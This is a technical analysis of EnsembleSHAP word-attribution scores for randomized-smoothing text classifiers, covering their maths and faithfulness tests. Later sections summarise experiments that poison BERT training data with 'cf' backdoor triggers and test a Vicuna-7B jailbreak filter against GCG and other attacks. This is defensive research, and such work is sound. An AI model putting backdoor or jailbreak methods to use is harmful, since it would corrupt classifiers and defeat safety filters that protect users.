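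Using the base model's probabilities instead of its labels also helps, because a label discards information about how close the decision was. In the model that adds up many small word weights, replacing the votes with an output proportional to the total would raise R² to 1. This would have the same effect as using 1.7 times as many sub-samples at P = 0.7 and 4.5 times as many at P = 0.95. Real probabilities would help less because they level off near 0 and 1. When the vote is unanimous, the labels can't rank the words, but the probabilities would still vary between sub-samples.

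However, these scores explain the average probability, not the vote share. The two can give different word rankings if a word often raises the model's confidence but seldom changes its label. Some systems, such as a jailbreak defence that labels responses by searching for keywords, have no suitable probability to use.

Balancing the draws makes the vote share more precise but comparisons between words slightly less precise. One way to balance them is to shuffle the 231 words and cut the list into five groups of 46, with one word left over, so that nearly every word appears once per shuffle. This equalises the appearances, but the normalised scores already correct for unequal counts. Strong words that are missing from one group must turn up in another, which steadies the vote share but also means that the votes of different groups tend to move in opposite directions. With R² = 0.5, this raises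 the variance of the difference between two words' scores by about 12%.

The classifier also can't pair each random subset with its complement, as is common in Shapley estimation. The complement of a 46-word sub-sample has 185 words, and the vote never includes copies of that length.

A different kind of pairing works well for deciding which of two words is more important. The first sub-sample is drawn at random from those that contain word i but not word j. The second replaces i with j and keeps the other 45 words. Both have the right length, and they usually receive the same label because they differ in only one word. Comparing their votes therefore cancels most of the noise.

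Suppose the true gap is 0.02 and the swap changes the label in 5% of pairs. About 320 pairs, or 640 runs, would bring the gap to two standard errors, compared with 17,000 ordinary sub-samples. If the swap changed the label in 20% of pairs, it would take about 2,600 runs. These runs provide little information about the other 229 words, so the method is best suited to close decisions, such as which of two words takes the last place in a reported top five.

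## Do the scores explain the smoothed classifier or the base model?

The scores explain the smoothed classifier. They also describe how the base model labels short, sub-sampled copies of the text, but not how it labels the whole text. The difference matters for phrases such as "not good", because most copies that keep "good" leave out "not".

### The score as a rate of change

The link to the smoothed classifier is exact when the classifier keeps each word independently. Give each word i its own keep probability p_i. The vote share is still a weighted average of the inclusion and exclusion shares:

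P = p_i × A_i + (1 − p_i) × B_i.

Neither A_i nor B_i depends on p_i, because keeping word i has no effect on which other words survive. P is therefore a straight-line function of p_i, with slope

∂P/∂p_i = A_i − B_i.

In the five-word review with every word kept 40% of the time, the vote share P is 0.76, and the slopes are 0.40 for "great", −0.60 for "dull" and 0 for the other words. If the classifier kept "great" half the time instead, P would rise by 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, to 0.80. P would be 1.00 if the classifier always kept "great" and 0.60 if it never did.

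Someone could measure these slopes by adjusting the keep probabilities and watching the vote share, without seeing the base model. EnsembleSHAP's score, A_i/d, differs from the slope but ranks the words in the same order, because the slope, A_i − B_i, equals (A_i − P)/(1 − p) when all words have the same keep rate p.

Each slope describes a change to one word. If the classifier kept both "great" and "dull" half the time, the two slopes together would predict a fall of 0.02 in the vote share. The actual fall would be 0.01 because the two words interact.

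When every copy contains exactly k words, the formula for P still holds, but keeping one word more often means keeping others less often. A_i − B_i then also includes the effect of displacing other words.

### Effects of single words, pairs and larger groups

To compare the vote with the base model, it helps to split the base model's output into separate effects. Let f(S) be its output when only the words in S are present. This can be a label, coded as 1 or 0, or the probability of a label. The effect of a group of words T is what remains of f(T) after subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups inside it, including the empty group:

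m(T) = f(T) − Σ m(R), summed over every R inside T other than T itself.

This split is possible for any function of the kept words, so the method works without assumptions about the model. Under the crude rule, the empty text has an effect of 1, "dull" has an effect of −1, and the pair "great, dull" has an effect of 1. All other effects are zero.

A copy contains a group of s words only if all s survive, which happens with probability p^s. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, prove that independent masking multiplies the effect of every such group by exactly this factor. The vote share is therefore

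P = Σ p^|T| × m(T).

For the review, this gives 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76, as before.

Taking the slope removes one factor of p, so a group of s words enters each of its members' scores with the factor p^(s−1). At a keep rate of 0.2, the factors are:

| Words in the group | Factor in the vote share | Factor in each word's A_i − B_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

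So a word's own effect counts in full toward its score, while an effect that needs a second word counts for only a fifth. In long texts, the factors are nearly the same when every copy keeps a fixed number of words. For example, when the classifier keeps 46 of 231 words, the factors in the vote share are 0.199 for effects that need one word, 0.039 for two and 0.0075 for three.

Larger groups can still matter in total because there are so many of them. Suppose a text contains ten positive words, and the base model returns "positive" if at least one is present. Each single word then has an effect of +1, each of the 45 pairs has −1, each of the 120 triples has +1, and the signs keep alternating for larger groups. At a keep rate of 0.2, the single words contribute 2 to the vote share, the pairs −1.8 and the triples 0.96. The total over all sizes is 0.89, which can't be calculated from the single-word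 effects alone.

The same text shows that the vote can depend on a word that the base model doesn't need. Deleting any one of the ten words from the full text leaves the base model's label unchanged, because the other nine remain. In the vote, each word has a slope of 0.13, which is the chance that a copy is missing the other nine.

### When a faithful explanation looks wrong

Consider a review that contains "not good" and is otherwise neutral. Suppose the base model gives "positive" a probability of 1 when its input contains "good" without "not", 0 when it contains both, and 0.5 when it doesn't contain "good". The smoothed classifier averages these probabilities over the randomly sub-sampled copies of the review.

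The base model classifies the full review correctly, giving "positive" a probability of 0. But at a keep rate of 0.2, only 4% of copies contain both words, while 16% contain "good" alone and 80% lack "good". The average probability of "positive" is 0.04 × 0 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.56, so the smoothed classifier returns "positive".

| Measure | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for the base model | 0 | −0.5 |
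| A_i − B_i for the vote | +0.3 | −0.2 |

An explanation based on the votes would list "good" as the main reason for the label. That explanation describes the vote correctly, and the mistake is the classifier's, though a reader who sees "not good" in the review might think the explanation is broken. The base model's Shapley values look more sensible, but they don't explain why the system returned "positive".

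Keeping more words would fix this error, because the average is 0.5 + 0.5p − p², which falls below 0.5 once the keep rate p exceeds one half. At those rates, however, the standard certificate can't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same if even one word is replaced.

Real reviews usually contain other evidence, so losing a negation will often do no harm. Still, Huang and colleagues' CERT-ED classifier lost the most accuracy on film reviews, and they suggest this is because sentiment is more likely to depend on small details, such as whether "not" is present.

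### Two meanings of removing a word

Shapley values and leave-one-out effects both require the classifier's output on a text with words removed. For a smoothed classifier, there are at least two ways to define that output.

Wang and Jia's game uses redrawing, in which the classifier draws k words from those that remain, so other words replace the missing ones. The alternative is to mask the missing words in place before sampling. The classifier still draws k of the original d positions, but some of those it draws are already blank, so some copies show fewer than k words.

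The difference grows as more words are removed. If half of a 231-word review is removed and the classifier keeps 46 words per copy, the base model still receives 46 words per copy with redrawing, but only about 23 with masking in place.

For the five-word review with k = 2, masking in place reduces the effect of "dull" from −1 to −0.4, because four of the ten possible pairs contain it. It reduces the joint effect of "great" and "dull" from 1 to 0.1, because only one pair contains both. The Shapley value splits each group's effect equally among its members, so "great" gets 0.05, "dull" gets −0.4 + 0.05 = −0.35, and the other words get 0.

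| Word | Leave-one-out, redrawing | Leave-one-out, masking in place | Shapley, redrawing | Shapley, masking in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.257 | 0.05 |
| acting, but, story (each) | 0.033 | 0 | 0.076 | 0 |
| dull | −0.300 | −0.300 | −0.285 | −0.35 |

Masking in place has two advantages. A word that has no effect on the base model's labels gets a score of exactly zero, because masking it frees no places for other words. Masking in place also requires no made-up payoff for short texts, since the base model can label a copy with one visible word or none.

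Its drawback is that measuring the effect of masking "great" in place requires labels for copies that show only one word, and the existing votes don't include any. The base model may also handle such copies badly if it was trained on copies with k words.

The two definitions agree when each word is dropped independently at a fixed rate, because removing one word doesn't change how often the others are kept. The leave-one-out effect is then p × (A_i − B_i), which can be computed from the existing votes.

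### How the choice can reverse a ranking

In the five-word review, both definitions rank the words in the same order. They don't always.

Suppose a spam filter's base model gives "spam" a probability of 0.05 for a message with no suspicious words. The word "winner" adds 0.12. The words "wire" and "transfer" add 0.8 if both are present and nothing if only one is. A message with all three words gets 0.97 from the base model. A smoothed classifier that averages these probabilities at a keep rate of 0.2 gives it only 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.106, and lets the message through. An analyst who wants to know which words counted most toward "spam" gets different answers from different measures:

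| Measure | "winner" | "wire" and "transfer" (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for the base model | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| A_i − B_i | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out effect on the vote | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Shapley value for the vote, masking in place | 0.024 | 0.016 |

The vote's Shapley value ranks "winner" first, while every other measure ranks the pair "wire" and "transfer" first. The pair adds 0.032 to the vote share. Leaving out either word loses all of that, so the leave-one-out effects count the same 0.032 twice, while the Shapley value divides it between the two words.

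The better ranking depends on what the analyst wants to know. Removing "wire" or "transfer" alone would lower the spam share most, but "winner" should get the largest part if the total is divided among the words.

The two rankings differ only at keep rates between 0.15 and 0.3. A_i − B_i ranks the pair higher when 0.8p exceeds 0.12, that is, when the keep rate p is above 0.15. The vote's Shapley value ranks it higher when 0.4p exceeds 0.12, that is, when p is above 0.3.

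Fixed-size copies can produce the same reversal. In a 100-word message with 20 words kept, the inclusion share A_i is 0.198 for "winner" and 0.227 for "wire", but their Shapley values with masking in place are 0.024 and 0.015. Wang and Jia's proof that EnsembleSHAP ranks words in Shapley order still holds for redrawing, but it doesn't extend to masking in place.

### Why training on masked text matters

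The base model's labels for incomplete copies determine the vote. A model trained only on full texts may treat the masks themselves as evidence for a label, or label copies poorly when most words are missing. Accurate scores would then describe a vote that depends on the masking as well as on the words.

This is why developers usually train the base model on incomplete copies. Wang and Jia fine-tuned BERT on masked samples for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on shortened texts because this gave better results.

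Training also changes which word effects the base model has. In the spam example, "wire" affects the original base model's score only when "transfer" is present. Even if the two words nearly always occur together in spam, masked copies will often contain one without the other, and a model trained on them can learn to treat either as a sign of spam. If either word now adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing more, the full message still gets 0.97, but the smoothed classifier's average rises from 0.106 to 0.362. A_i − B_i for "wire" rises from 0.16 to 0.64, and its Shapley value with masking in place rises from 0.016 to 0.144, so "wire" now ranks above "winner" on both measures.

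The two base models give the same output on the full message and on every message with all or none of the three words. Their votes differ by a factor of more than three, but an explanation of only their output on the full message couldn't distinguish them.

Training on masked copies can't recover a lost negation, but it can make the model less confident. If a quarter of the reviews that contain "good" negate it, a trained model might give a copy with "good" and no visible "not" a probability of 0.75 instead of 1. In the "not good" example, this would lower the average from 0.56 to 0.52, so the label would still be wrong, but by a smaller margin.

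Fine-tuning an existing classifier in this way changes the base model. The scores then describe a vote by the fine-tuned model and may be a poor guide to the original classifier. Running LIME or KernelSHAP on the fine-tuned model doesn't avoid this problem, and many of the copies of the input they use have lengths that didn't occur in fine-tuning.

In their jailbreak tests, Wang and Jia used the language model Vicuna-7B without fine-tuning it. The model's answer to an incomplete prompt may change because a harmful phrase is missing, or because the prompt no longer makes sense. Both causes affect the vote, but the scores can't separate them.

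### Deleting words instead of masking them

CERT-ED deletes each word independently, so the slope formula holds exactly. The group effects also shrink by p^s, since the words kept determine the shortened text. The set of effects changes, however, because deletion puts the remaining words next to each other, which can form phrases the author never wrote.

If the classifier deletes only "bad" from the review "not bad, good acting", the base model receives "not good acting". At a keep rate of 0.2, 3.2% of copies contain "not" and "good" but lack "bad". In those copies, "not" can push the prediction towards negative, even though the review is favourable. Masking "bad" instead of deleting it would leave a gap between "not" and "good", which a trained model could learn to treat with caution.

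For texts of above-average length, Huang and colleagues' AdaptDel sets the keep rate to a constant divided by the length, so the expected number of words kept stays the same. Removing a word shortens the text and therefore raises the keep rate of all the others. In this respect AdaptDel behaves like redrawing, even though it drops words independently.

Suppose such a classifier keeps two words on average, whatever the length of the input. For the five-word review, the keep rate is 0.4 and the vote share is 0.76. Without "but", the review has four words, so the keep rate rises to 0.5 and the vote share falls to 0.75. Leaving out "but" therefore has an effect of 0.01, although its A_i − B_i is zero. For "great", the leave-one-out effect is 0.26, compared with 0.16 at a fixed rate.

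A_i − B_i is still the correct slope for AdaptDel if the other words' keep probabilities are held fixed, but it no longer predicts what happens when a user deletes the word and resubmits the text. For texts short enough to get the minimum deletion rate, removing a word leaves the rate unchanged, so the fixed-rate result applies.

### Replacing words instead of removing them

Some smoothed classifiers, such as CluCERT, substitute words at random. If the classifier replaces each word independently, A_i is the vote share among copies that keep word i, and B_i is the share among copies that replace it. Their difference is still the slope of the vote share with respect to the probability of keeping word i, and interactions between original words still shrink by a factor of p^s.

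But the difference now measures the effect of using that word instead of a substitute, rather than the effect of including it at all. If the classifier replaces "great" with "excellent" or "superb", the base model will probably return the same label, so "great" will score close to zero even if its meaning decides the label.

This makes the scores less useful for finding which words a text's label depends on, but they may help find an attacker's substitutions. The film review turned negative when "expend" replaced "spend". Copies with an ordinary synonym in place of "expend" would probably be classified as positive again, so "expend" would get a high score for "negative".

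The copies may also preserve negation better. If "not" has no listed synonyms, the base model receives it in every copy, next to "good" or a synonym. But with no copies that lack "not", the votes can't supply a B_i for it, and an analyst would have to report its score as unknown rather than zero.

### What smoothing guarantees about an explanation

Users often reduce an explanation to a short list of important words. One way to test the list is to give the classifier only those words and check that it predicts the same label, then add other words back and check that the label doesn't change. An explanation that passes both checks is called stable.

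Unstable explanations can look convincing. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong kept only the quarter of a goldfish photo that the SHAP method ranked as most important. An image classifier labelled that quarter "goldfish" with 95.86% confidence. When they restored one more square patch, the label changed to "axolotl", with 55.14% confidence.

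Xue and colleagues prove that random masking limits such changes. Their method masks the unselected features in place, then keeps each remaining feature with probability p and averages the base model's class probabilities. By the same argument as for a replaced word, restoring one feature can change any class's average by at most p. If the gap between the two leading classes is g, adding up to

r = g / (2p)

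features can't change the label. With p = 0.2 and a gap of 0.8, the guarantee covers any two extra words. The gap can't exceed 1, so the radius is at most 1 at p = 0.5, 2 at p = 0.25 and 4 at p = 0.125. Above p = 0.5, there is no guarantee at all.

The same formula applies to removing unselected words from the full text, with the gap measured on the full text. In tests on 2,000 images, the guaranteed radii were larger for removal than for addition, because the base model receives more of the image and is more confident.

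The proof doesn't require the classifier to keep each feature independently of the others. Each feature can therefore have a fixed offset, with one random number drawn for each copy. The feature's offset plus that number, wrapped around at 1, determines whether the copy keeps the feature. This allows only 64 patterns of kept features, so Xue and colleagues compute the smoothed output exactly by running one copy for each pattern.

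This shortcut doesn't suit word scores. Words with the same offset appear in the same copies, so they get the same A_i. With 64 offsets, a 231-word review has at most 64 different scores, and at least four words must have the same score. The p^s rule also fails because it requires independence.

When the classifier keeps each word independently, the condition from CERT-ED's certificate also applies and can give a stronger guarantee. At p = 0.2, a gap of 0.976 is enough to cover three added words, whereas the original formula covers at most two.

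These guarantees are conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions or removals that changed the label, the explanations often held up to changes in as much as half the image. The guarantees also apply only to the smoothed classifier, and only to a chosen set of words. They don't show that the words are in the right order. Nor do they show that the set is short, because a set containing every word in the text is always stable.

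### Measuring stability by sampling

Jin and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing guarantee with a stability rate, the fraction of ways to add up to r features that leave the label unchanged. They estimate it by trying random additions. To estimate the rate within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 150 trials, whatever the length of the text. If the aim is only to show that at most 10% of additions change the label, 22 trials are enough, provided none of them does. This guarantee covers random additions, so an attacker could still look for one that works.

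The procedure works without smoothing, but it can also test a smoothed classifier. Each trial then requires a full vote, so 150 trials with 1,000 copies each would take 150,000 runs of the base model.

Jin and colleagues also argue that smoothing makes explanations more stable. They use the group effects to derive a lower bound on the stability rate, and show that smoothing multiplies the gap between this bound and 100% by p. A bound of 50% without smoothing becomes 90% at p = 0.2.

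The published proof miscalculates how added words change the output. It counts the effects of groups made up entirely of added words but omits groups that combine added words with words already in the explanation. For example, if the text is "not good" and the explanation is "good", adding "not" changes the sentiment model's probability of "positive" from 1 to 0. That change comes entirely from the pair of "not" and "good", which the proof omits, so the published limit is 100%. The true stability rate for adding up to one word is 50%, because adding nothing preserves the label and adding "not" changes it.

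Including the missing groups repairs the proof. Each of these groups contains at least one word, so smoothing still multiplies its effect by p or less, and the improvement by a factor of p remains. But the corrected limit is lower because it includes more effects.

A second, practical problem is that the comparison assumes the output is equally far from the decision boundary before and after smoothing, but smoothing usually shrinks that distance too. Suppose the boundary is 0.5, the explanation's words raise the output from 0.5 to 0.8, each added word lowers it by 0.2, and the words don't interact. One added word leaves the label unchanged, and two change it. Smoothing at p = 0.5 halves every effect, so the output starts at 0.65 and each added word lowers it by 0.1. One added word still leaves the label unchanged and two still change it, so the explanation is exactly as stable as before.

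Smoothing nevertheless generally improved stability in the experiments, even at keep rates of 0.5 and above, where Xue and colleagues' formula guarantees stability for at most one added feature. Jin and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa on 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, using 32 masked copies for each smoothed output. RoBERTa's stability improved more than that of the Vision Transformer, an image model with a similar architecture, but less than that of two older image networks. Each explanation in this test was a random quarter of the features, so the gains measure how smoothing changed the classifier's response to added words, not whether any method had found the important ones.

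## How well do the scores pick out the words that matter?

Deleting the words EnsembleSHAP ranks highest changes the smoothed classifier's label more often than deleting the words most other methods choose. Its top words also usually include those an attacker has planted. Its lead over the other methods is large on long film reviews and small on most other texts, and part of the lead comes from how Wang and Jia ran the competing methods.

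The main tests use a BERT model fine-tuned on masked text, with RanMASK voting over 1,000 sub-samples that each drop 80% of the words. They cover 200 test texts from each of the SST-2, IMDB and AG News datasets. The scores are compared with those from Shapley values, LIME and ICL, which gives a language model a list of masked copies with their labels and has it pick out the important words. All three methods explain the base model, and Shapley values and LIME each run it 1,000 times per text, as many times as the vote does.

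### Deleting the top-ranked words

The deletion test removes the highest-ranked words E(x) from a text x and repeats the vote. Wang and Jia define faithfulness as the share of texts whose label changes:

faithfulness = (number of texts with H(x) ≠ H(x without E(x))) / (number of texts),

where H is the smoothed classifier. On ordinary, unattacked texts, deleting the top 20% of words gave these rates:

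| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleSHAP | 0.605 | 0.745 | 0.410 |
| Shapley values | 0.530 | 0.330 | 0.280 |
| LIME | 0.145 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| ICL | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

With 200 texts, a rate between 0.3 and 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03. The IMDB lead over Shapley values is 83 texts, far more than chance could produce. The AG News lead is 26 texts, which is nearly three standard errors of the difference even if we treat the two results as independent.

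On SST-2 the lead is only 15 sentences. Both methods ran on the same sentences, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of sentences where exactly one method changed the label. If that number is 58 or fewer, the lead is significant at the 5% level. If the two methods succeeded independently of each other, it would be about 99, and the lead could easily be luck. Wang and Jia don't report the number.

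These rates are weak evidence of how close a ranking comes to the best possible one, because some labels survive any deletion of this size. For example, if each copy keeps four words of a 21-word sentence, about 60% of the original copies contain at least one of any four words chosen for deletion. The new vote, drawn from the remaining 17 words, has the same label shares as the other 40%. If the original vote share was above 0.80, more than half of those untouched copies must have voted for the label, so no choice of four words can flip it. In a 231-word review, nearly every copy contains at least one of the 46 deleted words, so there is practically no such limit. The rate of 0.605 on SST-2 could therefore be closer to its maximum than the 0.745 on IMDB is. The AG News rate may also be low because news items contain many words that indicate the topic, and plenty of these remain after a fifth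 of an item's words are deleted.

The test also records only whether the label changed, not how far the vote share fell. A ranking that cuts the share from 0.95 to 0.52 gets no credit, while one that cuts it from 0.51 to 0.49 gets full credit. Reporting the average fall in vote share would need no extra computation and would distinguish the methods better with the same 200 texts.

### Why the gap is widest on long reviews

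The Shapley estimates come from random orderings of the words. Each ordering restores one word at a time, so it takes about as many model runs as the text has words. 1,000 runs therefore cover about 47 orderings of a 21-word sentence but only about four of a 231-word review, which is far too few to rank the review's words.

On IMDB, the Shapley ranking looks mostly like noise after the first few words. Deleting 20% of the words instead of 10% raised the Shapley rate only from 0.300 to 0.330, while EnsembleSHAP's rate rose from 0.600 to 0.745. On SST-2, where the Shapley estimates are much better, the Shapley rate rose from 0.320 to 0.530.

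Giving each method the same number of runs makes the comparison fair in terms of compute, and EnsembleSHAP is a better choice than this Shapley estimator on long texts for a user limited to 1,000 runs. But the IMDB gap doesn't show that the base model's Shapley values pick out the wrong words, because 1,000 runs are too few to estimate those values accurately.

Wang and Jia's second comparison supports this reading. It adds five methods, again applied to the base model and tested on unattacked texts with 20% of the words deleted:

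| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleSHAP | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| ContextCite | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Beta-Shapley | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| L-Shapley | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| C-Shapley | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Beta-Shapley gives the sizes of word sets unequal weights, while L-Shapley and C-Shapley save runs by considering only nearby words. ContextCite ties with EnsembleSHAP on SST-2 and comes within 0.10 of it on IMDB. Each ContextCite run helps estimate every word's score, as each vote does for EnsembleSHAP. Most of the 0.415 gap between EnsembleSHAP and Shapley values on IMDB therefore probably comes from an inefficient Shapley estimator, and a smaller part from the difference between the base model and the vote.

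EnsembleSHAP's rates differ between the two comparisons, most of all on SST-2, where it scored 0.605 in the first and 0.68 in the second. This is probably because the second comparison used a smaller sample. All 36 of its rates, including those for 10% deletion, are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 texts. With that sample size, the standard error would be about 0.07, so the two SST-2 rates would be about one standard error apart. EnsembleSHAP's lead over ContextCite would be five texts on IMDB and two on AG News, which is too small to establish that EnsembleSHAP is better, though it is never worse in this table.

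LIME's rates are puzzlingly low. On SST-2 it reached only 0.145, while KernelSHAP and ContextCite, which also fit linear models to masked copies of the input, reached 0.66 and 0.68. Wang and Jia don't explain the gap. It suggests a problem with LIME's settings or with how they ranked its coefficients, so the figure is weak evidence against LIME in general.

### Finding words that an attacker planted

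Unlike deletion tests, tests on attacked texts have a correct answer to check against, because the researcher knows which words the attacker added or changed. Recall is the share of those words that appear in a method's list of top-ranked words.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to associate a meaningless trigger word with a chosen label. Wang and Jia altered 10% of the training texts by inserting ten trigger words into each, then activated the backdoor by inserting "cf" three times into each test text. When 80% of the words are dropped, only about half of the sub-sampled copies of a text contain "cf", yet the attack produced the attacker's label on 92% to 100% of texts.

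On IMDB, the five words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest included 89.2% of the triggers, compared with 49.1% for Shapley values. That is about 2.7 of the three triggers per review, against 1.5. With ten words listed, the recall was:

| Attack and dataset | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley values | LIME | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, SST-2 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.498 | 0.165 |
| Backdoor, IMDB | 0.932 | 0.608 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
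| Backdoor, AG News | 0.983 | 0.936 | 0.276 | 0.187 |
| Substitution, SST-2 | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.231 |
| Substitution, IMDB | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| Substitution, AG News | 0.529 | 0.523 | 0.262 | 0.060 |

The SST-2 tests are easy because a list of ten words covers almost half of an average sentence, so a random list would find about 42% of the triggers. LIME's 0.498 is barely above that, and ICL's 0.165 is well below it. On IMDB, a random list would find only about 4%, so EnsembleSHAP's 0.932 is impressive.

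The vote-based score identifies triggers well. Suppose every copy with a "cf" gets the attacker's label, and so do 10% of the copies without one. Each "cf" then has an inclusion share of 1, while ordinary words have about 0.54. With 1,000 sub-samples, the standard error is about 0.035, so the triggers are easy to distinguish from ordinary words.

Trigger words become hard to find when the text would have received the attacker's label without them. If 99% of the trigger-free copies also vote for that label, about 80 ordinary words in a 231-word review will have an estimated inclusion share of exactly 1 and tie with the triggers. Wang and Jia score all triggered texts that receive the attacker's label, which may include reviews that had it before the triggers were added. This could explain some of the triggers that EnsembleSHAP missed on IMDB.

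The small number of orderings again hurts the Shapley estimates on long texts. If one trigger is enough to change the label, only the first trigger restored in each ordering gets credit. With four orderings, an average of 2.4 of the three triggers come first at least once, so one trigger often gets no credit even in this ideal case. On SST-2, with about 40 orderings, each trigger comes first about 13 times, and Shapley values do almost as well as EnsembleSHAP.

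### Finding substituted words

TextFooler's substitutions are harder to find, and EnsembleSHAP's advantage mostly disappears. Shapley values do slightly better on SST-2, with a recall of 0.864 against 0.842 for EnsembleSHAP, and the AG News results are nearly equal. Each figure comes from at most 200 texts and has a standard error of up to about 0.03, so neither difference is meaningful.

On IMDB, EnsembleSHAP's ten highest-scoring words included 29% of the words TextFooler had substituted. A list of ten could include at most about 70% of them, because TextFooler replaced about 14 words in the average review. EnsembleSHAP's list contained 3.4 substituted words on average, while a random list would contain 0.6.

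Yet deleting the top 10% of words in the attacked IMDB reviews, about 23 words, changed the label 98% of the time. The two results are compatible because the substituted words aren't necessarily the ones that support the new label. In a favourable review that Wang and Jia reproduce, TextFooler replaced "Terrific" with "howling", "fine" with "OK" and "game" with "plot", and the label turned negative. An attack can succeed by replacing positive evidence with neutral words. These neutral words should get average scores, because the scores cover only the words now in the text, and criticisms that were already in the review may correctly rank higher. Recall can therefore be low even when the explanation is right, because it counts only the substituted words as correct answers.

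When 20% of the words are deleted from the substituted texts, EnsembleSHAP flips the label at rates of 0.88 on SST-2, 1.00 on IMDB and 0.97 on AG News, compared with 0.84, 0.84 and 0.96 for Shapley values. These texts are unusually easy to flip, probably because TextFooler left the vote close to even. At a vote share of 0.51, repeating a two-label vote with 1,000 new sub-samples would return the other label about a quarter of the time, with no words deleted. Even LIME's list, which did little better than chance at finding substituted words, flipped a third of the attacked IMDB reviews, compared with a tenth of the ordinary ones. On the backdoor texts, EnsembleSHAP has a clear lead only on IMDB, at 0.910 against 0.540. On AG News, it leads by one text, 0.795 to 0.790.

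### A filter that flags harmful requests

Wang and Jia also tested the scores on a jailbreak filter built around the language model Vicuna-7B, with 100 attack prompts for each of three attacks. They treated the harmful request hidden inside each prompt as the words that matter. EnsembleSHAP usually found more of the request than the other methods did, but its lead was smaller than on the IMDB triggers, and LIME sometimes found more.

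When each method listed ten words, EnsembleSHAP clearly led on one attack, with a recall of 0.379 against LIME's 0.281. On the other two attacks, their recalls were within 0.01 of each other. With 20 words listed, LIME was slightly ahead on the GCG attack. LIME's good results here are another reason to suspect that its settings, rather than the method itself, caused its poor results on film reviews and news.

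The filter flags a prompt if it labels more than 10% of the masked copies harmful, rather than requiring a majority. It labels a copy harmful if keywords in the model's response indicate a refusal. The low threshold stops more attacks but makes the deletion test harder to pass. If 60% of the copies are labelled harmful, deleting words must cut that share to 10% before the decision changes. The label being explained can also have a minority of the votes. The scores still show which words raise its share, but these words shouldn't be described as the ones behind a majority.

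On two newer attacks against GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ten-word segments as features, deleting the top 20% of segments changed the decision for 88% and 94% of prompts. Wang and Jia report no results on these prompts for other methods or for deleting random segments, so the rates don't show whether another ranking would do worse.

### Keeping fewer words per copy

Wang and Jia found that the scores recovered planted and substituted words about equally well at different dropping rates, but faithfulness fell when the classifier dropped 90% of the words. They attribute the fall to the classifier becoming insensitive to deletions.

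The limit on how many labels can be flipped in short sentences shows how this can happen. When each copy of a 21-word sentence keeps four words, deleting four words can flip the label only if its vote share is below about 0.80. When each copy keeps two words, only about 35% of the copies contain any of the deleted words, and the threshold drops to about 0.68. More labels then become impossible to flip, no matter how the words are ranked.

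This argument doesn't work for long reviews. Even with 90% of the words dropped, more than 99% of the copies of a 231-word review contain at least one of 46 words chosen for deletion. A second cause may be that the base model gives a default label when it sees too little evidence, and deleting more evidence can't change that label. RanMASK's accuracy on SST-2 was no better than guessing at 90% masking, as one would expect if most sentences got the same label.

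In either case, faithfulness fell because the classifier changed, not because the scores described it less accurately. Similarly, a faithfulness of 0.41 on one dataset and 0.745 on another doesn't mean that the explanations are worse on the first. Faithfulness is only comparable between methods tested on the same classifier and texts.

### Is deletion a fair test?

Researchers have criticised deletion tests for years because a text or image with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model may then change its answer because the input looks strange, not because the missing pieces mattered. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) raised this objection to the deletion score for images and proposed weighting each result by how normal the altered image looks.

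ROAR, an earlier proposal, retrains the model on inputs with the top-ranked features removed, so that such inputs resemble its training data. However, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts later work which found that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. A model retrained on those inputs can learn to use the shape.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on random deletions, which carry no information about any explanation. They then delete a random part of the top-ranked features, never more than the share deleted in fine-tuning. To check whether a test works, they add increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation and see whether the test ranks the noisier versions lower. They score the ranking from −1 (the right order) to +1 (the reverse). For one kind of explanation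 on the image dataset CIFAR-100, plain deletion scored 0.81, which means it tended to rank noisier versions higher, and F-Fidelity scored −0.60.

The problem nearly disappeared on text. For SST-2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, plain deletion ranked the explanations by added noise almost perfectly, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for many language tasks. But the noise levels in their check were 20 percentage points apart, so a test that can rank those explanations may still fail to separate two good methods such as EnsembleSHAP and ContextCite.

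Masked inputs should be less of a problem for a voting classifier, because its base model has been trained on masked text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that masked language models are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of words masked, and that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to make them lose the ability to handle masks at all. It proposes fine-tuning on masked text, then checking statistically that the masked inputs resemble the model's training data. Wang and Jia fine-tuned their BERT on masked text but don't report such a check.

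The structure of the vote also helps. If the classifier draws its usual number of words from those that remain and masks the rest, the original vote could have drawn every copy in the deletion test. The base model therefore still reads texts with 80% of their words masked, as it did in training. The competing methods query it on nearly complete and nearly empty texts, which are unlike its training texts. This may lower their scores for reasons unrelated to how well they work on an ordinary classifier.

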